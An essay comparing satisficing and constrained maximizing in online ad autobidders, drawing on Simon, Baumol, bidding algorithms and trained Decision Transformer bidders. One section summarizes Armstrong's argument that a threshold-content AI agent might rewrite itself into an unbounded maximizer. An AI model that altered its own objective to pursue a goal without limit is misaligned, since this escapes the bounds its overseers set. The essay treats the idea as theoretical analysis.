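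"Good enough" may also mean close to the best available. The philosopher Thomas Hurka calls this comparative satisficing and contrasts it with absolute-level satisficing, where an outcome only has to pass a fixed threshold. In the example, 19 conversions are possible, so a comparative satisficer that accepts 90% of the maximum needs 18. If prices halve and 39 become possible, it needs 36, while a bidder with a fixed threshold of ten still stops at ten.

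In practice, a comparative satisficer with a high standard is hard to distinguish from a maximizer that makes small mistakes. The usual bid formula is designed to maximize, but it is only guaranteed to come within a few ad impressions of the best result. In a large campaign, a result that close would meet most comparative standards.

Satisficing is also hard to test for from the outside. Tenenbaum (2015) describes it as a permission to choose any option above some threshold, even if a better one is available, and notes that its advocates generally claim only that this isn't irrational. Someone who always takes the best option never breaks such a rule. If a bidder regularly leaves affordable conversions unbought, that is therefore evidence against maximizing, but if it always buys them, it could be either a maximizer or a satisficer. Calling it a satisficer would require some other sign that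 it had a level at which it could have stopped.

### An agent content with a threshold

Researchers in AI safety became interested in satisficing because an AI that maximizes some quantity might take extreme measures to get a little more of it. An AI that only has to reach a set amount sounds safer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent whose utility, the measure of how much it prefers an outcome, is the number of paperclips it makes. Its goal is met when its expected utility, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, reaches 9, so a 90% chance of having made ten paperclips is enough.

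Armstrong argues that this agent could easily turn itself into a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer will produce at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer in the same position, so becoming one is a way to reach the threshold. If the agent can rewrite its own program, this may also be easier than working out a detailed plan. The title slightly overstates the conclusion, because an agent with no preference among options that reach 9 would accept the change but not necessarily want it.

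Several commenters disagreed. One asked why an agent that could already reach its threshold as a satisficer would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is itself an acceptable act, whereas staying a satisficer might not be enough to reach the threshold. Another commenter asked why the agent couldn't act like a maximizer when it needed to, without rewriting anything.

A commenter called BruceyB answered with a game show. Sally is content with an expected nine paperclips and faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer, she will take the nine if offered, so her expected total is 8.5, below her threshold of nine. She can reach her threshold only by making herself a maximizer before the toss, so that she holds out for ten. Another commenter pointed out that this is true only because Sally decides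 one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to change.

As far as anyone has described them, autobidders choose bids and cannot rewrite their own objectives, so the argument about self-modification has little direct bearing on them. The observation behind it still applies, because buying 19 conversions also meets the goal of a bidder that needs only ten.

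In a later post, *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong calls the satisficer underdefined, because many pathological behaviours are compatible with the definition. The usual definition specifies a utility and a threshold, but not how the agent chooses among the options that pass. A bidder that needs ten conversions at an average of $10 or less can buy the ten cheapest for $55, the ten priced from $5 to $14 for $95, or all 19 for $190.

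The tie-breaking rule then largely determines what the bidder buys. If the bidder breaks ties by choosing the most conversions, its purchases in the example are the same as a constrained maximizer's. If it chooses the lowest spending, it buys the ten cheapest and stops. Calling either bidder a satisficer leaves out the tie-breaking rule, whose effect an advertiser would notice.

### Maximizers with bounded utility

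Armstrong's satisficer differs from a maximizer whose utility has an upper bound. If a maximizer's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, a tenth adds nothing, but the agent still wants to be as sure as possible that it has nine. It might count them again and again to raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%. Armstrong's satisficer wouldn't recount once its expected utility had reached the threshold.

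The two agents also respond differently to long shots. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the threshold agent would accept the gamble, although it would almost certainly get nothing. The bounded maximizer values the prize as only nine paperclips, so it would find the gamble nearly worthless and much prefer nine paperclips for certain.

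The difference would matter in advertising, where nobody knows in advance which clicks will convert. Suppose two bidders each treat ten conversions as enough and buy clicks with a 4% conversion rate, with results reported only at the end of the month. The first is a threshold satisficer and can stop after 250 clicks, when the expected number of conversions reaches ten. The second maximizes the expected number of conversions but counts none beyond ten. Because the actual number will often be below ten, its expected score after 250 clicks is only about 8.8. It therefore keeps buying clicks, within its limits, to make a shortfall less likely.

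An agent with a bounded utility function may still never have enough. Another commenter suggested the utility function *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of paperclips. Nine paperclips give a utility of 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. Utility keeps rising but never reaches 1, so the agent always prefers one more. In the example, where every purchase is certain to produce a conversion, a bidder with this utility function would buy the same 19 conversions as an ordinary value maximizer. A bounded utility function in a bidder's code would therefore not show that the bidder ever has enough conversions.

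Simon's two classes can also be written as a utility function that assigns 1 to a satisfactory outcome and 0 to an unsatisfactory one. An agent that maximizes the expected value of this function maximizes its chance of a satisfactory outcome. With enough freedom to choose the function, we can describe almost any satisficer as a maximizer, so the label matters less than whether there is a quantity the agent can have enough of.

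### Enough of what?

Tucker holds that satisficing is always relative to a particular good, so a person can satisfice about one thing while maximizing another. Simon likewise allowed a choice to have several payoffs, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, each with its own aspiration level. A target-CPA bidder deals with at least two quantities, average cost and the number of conversions, and the advertiser sets a level only for cost.

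The table shows what three bidders would buy in the example, with a $10 target and an ample budget.

| What the bidder wants | Conversions at the original prices | Conversions if every price halves |
|---|---|---|
| An average cost of $10 or less, and nothing else | Any number from 0 to 19 | Any number from 0 to 39 |
| Ten conversions and no more, at an average of $10 or less | 10 | 10 |
| As many conversions as possible at an average of $10 or less | 19 | 39 |

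A bidder that satisfices about cost alone could buy the single $1 conversion and stop, or even buy nothing, since spending nothing breaks no limit. No advertiser would pay for such software, so a plausible account of a target-CPA bidder has to say how it treats volume. The bidder in the second row has a volume that counts as enough, but the advertiser would have to supply that number, and the target-CPA setting doesn't include it. Google's instruction to get as many conversions as possible, if taken literally, also rules out that bidder.

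The bidder in the third row is the constrained maximizer. In a sense it satisfices about cost, since it gains nothing from a lower average cost in itself. But it still uses low prices, because they leave it more to spend on other conversions. Its indifference to cost can be observed only when there are no more conversions to buy.

It is accurate to say that a value maximizer satisfices about cost and maximizes conversions. But this description predicts exactly the same purchases as "constrained maximizer", and it may wrongly suggest that the bidder stops seeking more conversions once its average cost is below $10.

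Satisficing about cost also doesn't explain why Google's August 2026 change moved budget-limited campaigns closer to their targets. If a bidder only has to keep its average cost per conversion at or below $10, then 125 conversions at $8 and 100 at $10 are both acceptable, and a bidder already getting the 125 has no reason to switch to the 100.

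## How a constraint differs from a ceiling on the goal

In the example with one conversion for sale at each whole-dollar price, a bidder may stop at ten conversions because of a constraint (it has spent its $55 budget) or because of a ceiling on its goal (it has no use for an eleventh). It buys the same conversions in either case.

### Removing options or changing their ranking

A constraint removes options. Let *F* be the set of bidding plans that an agent's limits allow, and *N* the number of conversions a plan brings. A constrained maximizer chooses the plan in *F* with the largest *N*. Suppose the target is $10 per conversion and the budget is ample. A plan that buys 20 conversions for $210 is outside *F* because it averages $10.50 per conversion. The bidder would rank that plan above the 19-conversion plan it chooses, but the target rules it out.

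A ceiling changes how the agent ranks its options without removing any. It replaces the goal *N* with min(*N*, *K*), the smaller of *N* and some fixed number *K*. If *K* is 10, 9 conversions score 9, while 10 and 19 conversions both score 10, so the agent can still buy 19 but gains nothing over buying 10.

In a 1953 draft of his paper on rational choice, Simon listed the alternatives open to the chooser and the relationships that determine their payoffs as separate givens of any choice. A constraint removes some of the alternatives, while a ceiling on the goal changes how much the chooser cares about their payoffs.

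The quota bidder in this section has a ceiling of ten conversions and, among plans that reach it, takes the cheapest.

A constraint can also limit the goal itself. A hotel with ten free rooms might forbid its software to win more than ten bookings. The rule *N* ≤ 10 is a constraint because it removes options, but it stops the bidder at the same number as a ceiling of ten would. The two differ if an eleventh booking arrives free of charge, because a bidder with a ceiling can accept it without loss, while the hotel's bidder has to refuse. They also differ when nobody knows which clicks will convert, because the ceiling encourages buying extra clicks as insurance and the constraint encourages stopping early.

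### What a cost target leaves open

A target CPA doesn't limit conversions in this way. Neither *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) nor *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) includes a direct limit on the number of conversions in the bidder's problem.

The target limits a ratio and the budget limits a total, as Feng and colleagues define them, and this makes them behave differently as a campaign grows. A target *T* allows *N* conversions for *S* dollars if

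*S* ≤ *T·N*

Multiplying both sides by any positive number *k* gives

*kS* ≤ *T·kN*

so *kN* conversions for *kS* dollars are allowed too. If the bidder may buy 19 conversions for $190, it may also buy 19,000 for $190,000. The limit is scale-free, meaning that it restricts the terms on which the bidder buys and says nothing about the amount.

A budget isn't scale-free, because *kS* eventually exceeds *B* as *k* grows. But it limits spending directly and conversions only through their prices. A $55 budget can buy ten conversions at an average cost of $5.50 and 100 at an average of 55 cents, while a quota of ten conversions stays at ten at either price.

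### Doubling the market

We can test whether an agent has a ceiling by keeping its limits fixed, giving it more opportunities, and seeing whether it gets more conversions. If all the old plans are still allowed and at least one new plan yields more conversions than the agent had before, a constrained maximizer must move to a plan with more. An agent that has already reached its ceiling *K* has no reason to move, because its old plan still gets the highest possible score.

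In the example, let the market offer two conversions at each whole-dollar price instead of one, and then ten.

| Bidder | One at each price | Two at each price | Ten at each price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 target, ample budget | 19 for $190 | 38 for $380 | 190 for $1,900 |
| $55 budget | 10 for $55 | 13 for $49 | 28 for $54 |
| Quota of ten at the lowest cost | 10 for $55 | 10 for $30 | 10 for $10 |

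When the market doubles, the target bidder's purchases double too. It still pays up to $19 for a conversion and averages exactly $10. The budget bidder gains less. It buys two conversions at each price from $1 to $6 and one at $7, and the remaining $6 is $1 too little for another. The quota bidder buys the same number of conversions as before and spends $25 less.

Before the change, the budget bidder and the quota bidder bought the same ten conversions at the same prices. Examining that choice more closely couldn't have distinguished them, because they differ in what they would do once the market changed.

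Raising the budget by $11 would also distinguish the two bidders, because the budget bidder would buy the eleventh conversion and the quota bidder would leave the money unspent. The quota bidder's budget therefore has a shadow price of zero even when it could afford more conversions.

An advertiser can't double a market at will, but adding search terms or a new region to a campaign has a similar effect. A bidder with a $10 target and a ceiling of 30 conversions would buy 19 in the original market, just like a bidder with no ceiling, and would look like a maximizer until the market offered more than 30. Buying more after an expansion therefore shows only that the bidder has no ceiling at or below its earlier amount. Repeatedly leaving allowed conversions unbought is stronger evidence of a ceiling, provided that the bidder's objective is conversions rather than profit.

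The test has to offer cheaper conversions as well as more of them. If the supply at $1 became unlimited and no conversion cost less, the budget bidder would buy 55 conversions however much the market grew, which looks like a ceiling of 55. But if the price fell to 50 cents, the bidder would buy 110.

A satisficer could also pass the test eventually if its aspiration level rises, as Simon expected it to. A quota bidder whose quota rose from 10 to 13 would get as many conversions as the budget bidder. The test must therefore hold the aspiration level fixed along with the other limits, which is easy in a worked example but hard with a person. With software, the difficulty depends on whether someone has programmed the level to change.

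### Is the goal just one more requirement?

Simon doubted that the distinction between a goal and a constraint meant much in practice. *組織論的目的論について* (稲村 [Inamura], 1972) sets out the argument he made in his 1964 article, "On the Concept of Organizational Goal". In real decisions, an action is acceptable only if it meets a whole set of requirements. People often call one of these the goal, but Simon saw the choice as largely arbitrary, a matter of convenience in language or analysis. He thought it more useful to regard the whole set as the goal.

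In his example, someone has to choose a diet, knowing the price and nutritional content of each food, how much of each nutrient a person needs, and what the budget allows. If cost is the pressing concern, we say the goal is to feed people adequately as cheaply as possible. If nutrition is more pressing, we say the goal is a nutritious diet that is also economical. Either way, the diet has to meet both the nutritional and the financial requirements, and the wording doesn't change what people eat.

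The $55 basket meets two requirements, at least ten conversions and at most $55 in spending. In the original market, only this basket, made up of the ten cheapest conversions, meets both. The budget bidder treats conversions as the goal and spending as the constraint. The quota bidder can be described as minimizing spending subject to getting at least ten conversions. Switching which requirement is called the goal and which the constraint doesn't change what either bidder buys.

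In the doubled market, the choice of goal changes the result a great deal. Many baskets now meet both requirements, from ten conversions for $30 to 13 for $49, and the requirements don't rank them. The bidder that maximizes conversions buys 13 for $49, while the bidder that minimizes spending buys ten for $30. The same would happen with the diet if food prices fell. A household that wants adequate food at the lowest cost would spend less, and one that wants the best nutrition its budget can buy would eat better.

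Simon's argument holds when every requirement is a threshold. An agent that wants at least ten conversions for at most $55, and nothing else, has no single goal, and calling one of the thresholds "the goal" adds no information. The standard autobidding problem differs because it includes a line with no threshold, "maximize Σ *v·x*". Which quantity the agent maximizes without a threshold is a fact about the agent, and it affects the agent's behaviour as soon as the market changes.

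This may be less of an objection to Simon than it seems. He was describing organizations, and he thought people in them seldom maximize anything. If each manager checks plans against a set of minimum standards, there may be no quantity they are trying to make as large as possible. Simon clearly separated goals from constraints in an essay on the different senses of rationality, where he was defining the economists' idea rather than his own. Behaviour is rational in that sense if it suits given goals within given conditions and constraints. It therefore depends on the actor "in only a single respect - his goals", and the constraints belong to the situation. An autobidder's target is like one of these constraints from the software's side, because the advertiser supplies it and the software has to work within it.

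Simon did allow for one difference among requirements. As Inamura reports, some requirements help a person come up with possible actions, and others test those actions. This is not the difference between a constraint and an open-ended goal. A chess player looking for ways to put pressure on an opponent finds several moves, then rejects those that invite a stronger or faster counterattack. Both requirements matter, but pressure seems more like the goal because the search started from it.

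Two departments with the same list can therefore appear to have different goals. In the doubled market, a sales team might start with plans that bring many conversions and check that they cost no more than $55, while a finance team starts with cheap plans and checks that they bring at least ten conversions. The sales team might settle on 13 conversions and the finance team on ten, though each would accept the other's plan. If the market doubled again, either team could keep its plan, whereas a maximizer would have to buy more.

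### A firm that maximizes sales

Economists have had a version of this dispute about companies. In the late 1950s, William Baumol proposed that large corporations try to maximize sales revenue while keeping profit at or above some minimum. *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020) traces how he arrived at the idea and lists his reasons. Managers run these companies without owning them, and their pay and responsibilities depend more on the size of the business than on its profit. Falling sales also weaken a company's market power and put off customers, retailers and the people who finance it.

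A target-CPA bidder with an ample budget is a special case of Baumol's firm. If the target is $10 and each conversion counts as $10 of revenue, spending no more than $10 per conversion means making a profit of at least zero. The bidder maximizes sales subject to that minimum profit.

Baumol's firm would normally want a profit above zero. If its minimum is $30, it stops at 15 conversions, which bring in $150 and cost $120. When the market doubles, it buys 34 conversions for $306 and makes a $34 profit. It stops there because the next conversion would cost $18 and reduce profit to $26. Its sales more than double because the minimum stays at $30 while the market grows. A minimum profit in dollars therefore isn't scale-free, but it doesn't put a ceiling on sales.

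Haveman and De Bartolo (1968), in *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model*, wrote out the firm's problem in full. If *x* is output, *a* is the amount of advertising, *D*(*x*, *a*) is the price at which customers will buy that output, *C* is the cost of production, *A* is the cost of advertising and *π* is the minimum profit, the firm must

maximize *x·D*(*x*, *a*)

subject to *x·D*(*x*, *a*) − *C*(*x*) − *A*(*a*) ≥ *π*

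In Baumol's model, more advertising always brings more revenue. A firm with profit above the minimum can therefore spend the surplus on ads and sell more, so a firm that has maximized its sales has no surplus profit left. The target bidder does much the same when it uses what it saves on cheap conversions to buy expensive ones.

Haveman and De Bartolo also corrected an earlier version of the model, by R. L. Sandmeyer, in which extra output cost nothing to make. They showed that when extra output does cost something, the firm can increase its revenue by producing a little less, raising the price and spending the saved production costs on advertising. This is a maximizer's calculation, because the firm compares the revenue from a dollar spent on production with the revenue from a dollar spent on advertising. A firm content with its present sales would not need to make that comparison.

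In a January 1958 letter to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, which Chirat found in Galbraith's papers, Baumol called his theory a constrained maximization. Chirat likewise separates Baumol from Simon, Richard Cyert and James March, who rejected the assumption that firms are fully rational as well as the assumption that they maximize profit. *Production theory with profit‐constrained revenue‐maximization* derives a general version of Baumol's theory and finds it analogous to the standard theories of production and consumption, which describe maximizers.

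In his Nobel lecture, Simon listed Baumol's theory among attempts to build behavioural assumptions into the theory of the firm, along with those of Cyert and March and several others. Most of these, he said, replace short-run profit maximization with goals defined as targets, and so are "to greater or lesser degree satisficing theories".

How a firm responds to a larger market helps to classify it. When demand grows, Baumol's firm sells more and its profit stays at or near the minimum. It satisfices about profit and maximizes sales. In Inamura's account, Cyert and March's firm has five main goals, for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. These are independent constraints with no necessary order of importance, and the firm has to satisfy all of them. Once it has, it has no reason to sell more in a larger market until it raises the level it set for one of its goals. Simon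 groups the two firms together, which makes sense if we judge firms by whether they maximize profit, since neither does. But only Cyert and March's firm can reach a level of sales that it considers enough.

The minimum-profit rule has the effect of a ceiling on profit. Baumol's firm gives absolute priority to reaching the minimum, and beyond it an extra dollar of profit matters only for the sales it can pay for. As long as some plan reaches *π*, we could rewrite the rule without changing purchases by having the firm first maximize min(profit, *π*) and then maximize sales among the plans that tie. The target constraint in autobidding can be rewritten the same way, with a ceiling on the value of leftover allowance but none on conversions.

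The correspondence also gives Simon some support. Galbraith objected that Baumol's firms pursued sales when they set prices but profit when they decided on investment. Baumol conceded that sales and profit can't each be more important than the other, and that firms compromise between them in different ways. Constrained maximization was the best general approximation he could offer. In a later model, from 1962, the firm maximizes sales growth, and profit is a means of paying for that growth instead of a constraint. An economist modeling a real company has some freedom over which quantity to call the goal, but each choice leads to different predictions.

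Baumol predicted that his firm would raise its price if its overheads, the costs that don't vary with sales, increased. It would give up some sales to earn profit it had previously forgone. A profit-maximizing firm would have no reason to change its price, because higher overheads reduce its profit by the same amount at every price. In the bidding example, a $30 overhead that counts against the target would cut the target bidder from 19 conversions to 15. A profit maximizer that values a conversion at $10 would still buy ten, as would the quota bidder.

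### Contracts, shares, caps and impossible targets

Some advertising products are harder to classify, often because the same number can be a ceiling for one agent and a constraint for another. In a guaranteed-delivery contract, a publisher promises to show an advertiser's ad a set number of times, say one million, over an agreed period for an agreed price. Showing the ad 1.2 million times earns the publisher nothing more, so software whose only job is to fulfil the contract has a ceiling of one million views. If the site's traffic doubles, the software still delivers one million, and the publisher can sell the rest to someone else. For a publisher trying to maximize revenue, the contract is a constraint because it requires the publisher to set aside at least one million views before selling the others.

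Target impression share, a bidding strategy in Google Ads, aims to show an ad in a chosen percentage of the auctions it is eligible for. Suppose 40 auctions are available at prices from $1 to $40, and a bidder has to win 25% of them as cheaply as it can. It buys the ten cheapest for $55, as the budget bidder and the quota bidder did. If supply doubles to 80 auctions, it buys 20 for $110, which misleadingly looks like maximizing. It buys more only because a larger market raises the number of wins needed to reach the same share. If every price halves instead, the number of auctions stays the same, so the bidder still buys ten and pays $27.50, which reveals the ceiling on its share.

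A frequency cap limits how often the same person sees an ad. With a cap of three views a week and an audience of 1,000 people, a bidder that wants as many views as possible can get at most 3,000 a week, however cheap they become. The cap is a constraint because it rules out a fourth view for each person, but with a fixed audience it also puts an upper limit on the goal. Offering more ad space for the same 1,000 people won't make the bidder buy more than 3,000 views, but adding another 1,000 people will. A fair test for a ceiling on the goal therefore has to add options that the agent's limits allow. If the advertiser chose the cap because a fourth view persuades nobody, the advertiser has a ceiling for each person, and the software receives it as a constraint.

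A target can also be so tight that the bidder buys nothing. If the target is 90 cents and the cheapest conversion costs $1, the constrained maximizer buys none, because zero is the most its target allows. It still buys none when the market doubles, because the new conversions also cost at least $1. Someone who saw only these purchases might conclude that its goal was zero conversions. If prices halve, however, it buys two, at 50 cents and $1, for an average of 75 cents.

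## Real bidders that miss the optimum

The constrained maximizer in the worked example buys exactly 19 conversions because it has the price list. A real autobidder has to predict which clicks will convert and how rivals will bid, so it usually gets fewer conversions than it could have, or overshoots its target. Such a bidder is by definition a satisficer in Simon's broader sense, which covers anyone who finds the best answer to a simplified problem. In the narrower sense, a satisficer stops trying for more once it reaches a set level, and a bidder can fall short of the maximum without having such a level. How a bidder corrects its errors is better evidence of its objective than whether it reaches the maximum.

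### Learning the charge from one auction to the next

The bid formula includes a charge for breaking the target, and the right charge depends on auctions that haven't happened yet. The method of Feng and colleagues starts with a guess and revises it after every auction. It counts each expected conversion as worth the target, so at a $10 target a certain conversion has a value *V* of $10. The bid is

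*V* + *V*/*c*

where *c* is the charge (the earlier *α* multiplied by *T*). After the auction, the bidder works out *g*, which is *V* minus the price it paid, or zero if it lost. It then multiplies the charge by

exp(−*s·g*)

where *s* is a step size equal to 1/√*m* for a campaign of *m* auctions.

In a campaign of 100 auctions, *s* is 0.1. The method assumes that values and prices lie between 0 and 1, so this example sets one unit of money to $20. The charge starts at 1, which makes the first bid $10 + $10, or $20. If the bidder wins and pays $4, it has $6 of its allowance left, so *g* is 0.3 and the charge falls to exp(−0.03), or about 0.97. The next bid is then $10 + $10/0.97, or about $20.30. If the price is $18 instead, *g* is −0.4, the charge rises to about 1.04, and the next bid is about $19.61.

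The steps add up, so the bid depends on the running total of unspent allowance. The bidder offers about $23.50 when it is $60 under its allowance and about $17.41 when it is $60 over. The bid never falls below $10, however large the overspend, but as it nears $10, new purchases add almost nothing to the overspend.

A satisficer that accepts any average below $10 would need only the half of this rule that lowers bids. The other half raises bids whenever there is allowance to spare, and keeps raising them as long as the surplus grows. This is evidence against satisficing, but a target tracker would also raise its bids here, so the rule doesn't show whether the bidder is a target tracker or a constrained maximizer.

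### What regret measures

Feng and colleagues judge the method by its regret, which is the expected gap between the total value the bidder wins and the most it could have won while meeting the target if it had known every auction in advance. They prove that over *m* auctions, regret is at most a constant times √*m*, and total spending exceeds what the target allows by at most 2√*m*·log *m*. The proof assumes that the auctions are truthful, that the bidder knows each conversion's expected value, and that every auction is drawn independently from the same distribution.

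If the constant were 1, regret could reach 100 units over 10,000 auctions and 1,000 units over a million, so the maximum regret per auction would fall from 1% of a unit to 0.1%. The limit on overspending is looser. With natural logarithms, it allows an average of about 18% of a unit per auction over 10,000 auctions and just under 3% over a million. A small campaign could therefore miss its target badly without contradicting the theorem.

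A satisficer's regret grows much faster than the learner's. Suppose the best possible bidding wins 0.1 units of value per auction, and a comparative satisficer accepts 90% of the best result. Its regret is 0.01 units per auction, or 100 units over 10,000 auctions and 10,000 units over a million. The satisficer and the learner could be equally far from the maximum after 10,000 auctions, but after a million the satisficer would be ten times further away. A bidder with a fixed quota of conversions does worse still, because its regret eventually grows almost as fast as the value available in the market.

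In a second version of the method, the bidder keeps strictly within its target. It first bids lower than it should to build up unspent allowance, then uses this reserve to cover later overspending. The guarantee on regret weakens to order √*m*·log *m*, and a further version extends it to a bidder that also has a budget. Because the bidder is saving allowance to buy more later, the campaign comes in under its target during the first phase and leaves affordable conversions unbought. From the outside, this looks a lot like satisficing.

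Real autobidders also have to estimate the values that the theorem takes as known. If a bidder predicts a conversion rate of 4% and the true rate is 3%, it needs about 33 clicks per conversion instead of 25, and each conversion costs a third more than it intended. Han, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*, add that auction results often arrive late and that different kinds of traffic follow different patterns. They correct each prediction using past errors on similar traffic, then feed the corrected value into the method of Feng and colleagues. On public data from Alibaba and industrial data from an e-commerce platform, the corrected bidder won more value and violated its target by less than the uncorrected version. Prediction errors had caused the uncorrected version to miss conversions, and the bidder bought more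 once its predictions improved.

### Scores that put a price on missing the target

Much recent research trains bidders on records of past campaigns instead of deriving their bids from a formula. The researchers then need a score for comparing bidders that miss their targets by different amounts. *Autobidding* benchmarks usually treat the budget as a hard limit and the target as a soft one. In *AuctionNet* (2024), a public benchmark that simulates a large ad market, a bidder can't exceed its budget, but it can exceed its target CPA and lose part of its score:

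score = min{(*T*/CPA)^γ, 1} × total value won

Researchers normally set *γ* to 2. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* that a platform can stop spending when the budget runs out, but the true CPA is known only after the bidding period ends.

This is the same one-sided shape as the score JD.com uses for its strict-target campaigns. The score has no ceiling, since every extra conversion counts in full as long as the average cost stays at or below the target. But the target is not strictly a constraint, because a bidder can sometimes raise its score by breaking it. Suppose the target is $10 and a bidder can win 100 conversions at an average of $10, or 110 at an average of $10.30. The first plan scores 100 and the second about 103.7. A hard limit of $10 would rule out the second plan, but a bidder trained on this score should prefer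 it.

Uncertainty can push a maximizer of this score well above or below its target. In the worked example, suppose all prices turn out either 20% higher or 20% lower than listed, with equal probability, and the bidder has to decide in advance how many conversions to buy. With *γ* at 2, the best plan is to buy 24, at an average cost of $10 if prices are low and $15 if they are high. With *γ* at 5, the best plan is to buy only 16, at an expected average cost of $8.50. The second bidder would usually look as if it had settled for less than its target allows, even though it is maximizing its expected score.

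Gao and colleagues measured how the penalty affects a trained bidder. They trained three copies of their system on a version of the benchmark where conversions are rare, one with no penalty, one with a penalty power of 2 and one with a power of 5. The copy with no penalty won the most value, 41.4, against 39.9 and 39.1 for the other two. But when the researchers scored all three with a power of 5, it got only 23.6, against 33.3 and 33.5. The penalized copies won about 4% to 6% less value but stayed closer to the target.

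### Asking a bidder for a result

Many of these trained bidders take an instruction that looks like an aspiration level. They are built on the Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns from logged runs of a task. For a bidder, a run might be one campaign over one day. Each step of the log records the situation, the bid multiplier the old bidder chose, and the return-to-go, which is the value the campaign won in the rest of the run. The network learns to predict the multiplier from the situation and the return-to-go. When it bids in a live campaign, the rest of the day hasn't happened yet, so someone has to supply the return-to-go as an instruction.

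*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the procedure. The user requests a total return, the network chooses an action, and the program reduces the request by whatever the action earned before the next step. If the request is 100 conversions and the first hour brings eight, the next request is for 92. The network may imitate mediocre runs if the request is too low, and a request that is too high may be unlike anything in its data.

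Simon's satisficer accepts any result at or above its aspiration level, whereas the request specifies which kind of past run the network should imitate. A network given a request for 100 conversions has learned to act like campaigns that won about 100, so 130 would be as much of a departure as 70. The network is therefore closer to a target tracker that tracks volume than to a satisficer. Still, a network that followed a modest request exactly would stop well short of the maximum, so it matters what its operators request.

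Developers often ask a Decision Transformer for the highest return they think possible. *Optimal Return-to-Go Guided Decision Transformer for Auto-Bidding in Advertisement* (Jiang, 2025) trains the system to forecast the highest return in its data for the current situation, and requests that return. It then generates new runs in a simulator and adds the best of them to the training data, so later requests can be higher. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) uses a Decision Transformer as a comparison and requests the best value achievable within the constraint. An aspiration level set at the maximum has no practical effect, because the bidder can never exceed it.

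Other systems request less. In *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026), a separate planner must divide a long-term goal into requests for single episodes, so the planner determines whether to request "the most" or "enough." When Gao and colleagues deployed their bidder, GAVE, they requested the number of conversions the campaign had been expected to win the previous day. This is the closest to Simon's aspiration level, which also follows recent experience. If a market doubled overnight, the first day's request would still reflect the smaller market.

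However, GAVE is also trained to go beyond the runs it imitates. For each logged multiplier, it proposes an alternative between 0.5 and 1.5 times as large, predicts the future score of both, and shifts towards the alternative if its predicted score is higher. A second part of the network estimates roughly the highest score reachable from each situation, and training steers the alternatives towards that score. In simulated days of 48 half-hour steps with 48 competing bidders, GAVE scored 376 at the standard budget, compared with 359 for the best rival system and 329 for a plain Decision Transformer.

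The bidder in *PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the money it has left and the conversions it still has to win. The money starts at the full budget, and the conversions start at the budget divided by the target CPA. With a $1,000 budget and a $10 target, the initial request is for 100 conversions. If the bidder has won only 40 by the time it has spent $500, it must win the other 60 at an average of $8.33 each, so it bids more cautiously.

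On its help page, Google seems to promise the same 100 conversions for that budget and target. If conversions are available at $8 each, the bidder would reach 100 with $200 unspent. If 100 is an aspiration level, the bidder would stop there, which would make it a satisficer whenever conversions were cheap.

The training again suggests maximizing rather than satisficing. PRO-Bid tries multipliers close to its own choice, predicts the total conversions and cost from each, and shifts towards those with a higher penalized score. That score doesn't level off at the requested number. Without this step, the bidder won about 380 conversions in the benchmark instead of 390.

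Wu and colleagues also varied the CPA limit, and the bidder's results improved as the limit loosened. This is hard to reconcile with an aspiration level, because a looser limit lowers the number of conversions requested. At a target of $12.50, the same $1,000 corresponds to only 80 conversions. Lighter penalties may explain part of the improvement, but a bidder that stopped at the requested number should have bought less.

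GAVE and PRO-Bid also missed the optimum in different ways in the benchmark tests by Wu and colleagues. GAVE won slightly more value (400 against 390), but its CPA averaged 4% above the target and exceeded it in 48% of runs. PRO-Bid's CPA averaged 14% below the target and exceeded it in 23% of runs, which gave it the better score, 372 against 363. A tight budget or a margin for error would produce the same below-target average, but an advertiser who saw only that average might conclude that PRO-Bid was satisficing.

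Researchers in this field treat imitation of past results as a defect. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) describes being unable to explore beyond fixed data as a bottleneck. Yuan and colleagues address this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. They add safeguards against unreliable predictions because experimenting with live bids risks advertisers' money. Some of a trained bidder's caution comes from safeguards like these.

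### What happens when advertisers move the target

Google doesn't publish its bidding code, but its advice to advertisers gives some idea of how the bidder responds to a looser target. Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* warns that a major change in targets can have "a similarly sized impact on spend or volume". *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google product manager Tal Akabas said in October 2026 that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to a new target. A constrained maximizer should also scale its bids this way if conversions are spread evenly across prices, because its best bid is then always twice the target. A bidder that only had to keep its cost acceptable could leave its bids unchanged when the target went up.

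Google also offers simulators that use recent auctions to estimate what a campaign would have spent and won at other targets. In an example from the launch of the target CPA simulator, raising the target from $9.00 to $11.30 would add nearly $3,700 in spending and 175 conversions, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AdWords Adds Bidding Tools For Target CPA And Target ROAS*. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google AdWords Automated Bidding Tools* reports a starting point of about 740 conversions a week and a gain of 280. Only the gain of 175 fits the spending figure, because 740 conversions at $9.00 cost $6,660 and 915 at $11.30 cost about $10,340.

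The extra conversions in this example cost about $21 each, nearly twice the new target. A bidder that never paid more than the target for any single conversion would not buy them, but the constrained maximizer would, as it did when its target rose in the worked example.

A simulator's estimate is weaker evidence than an experiment because it is Google's forecast of its own bidder. It also leaves out campaigns limited by budget, which are an important group. The launch example assumed no budget restriction, and Google's *Estimate your results with bid, budget, and target simulators* warns that estimates may be unavailable if a campaign has come close to its average daily budget in the past week.

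### Paying to explore

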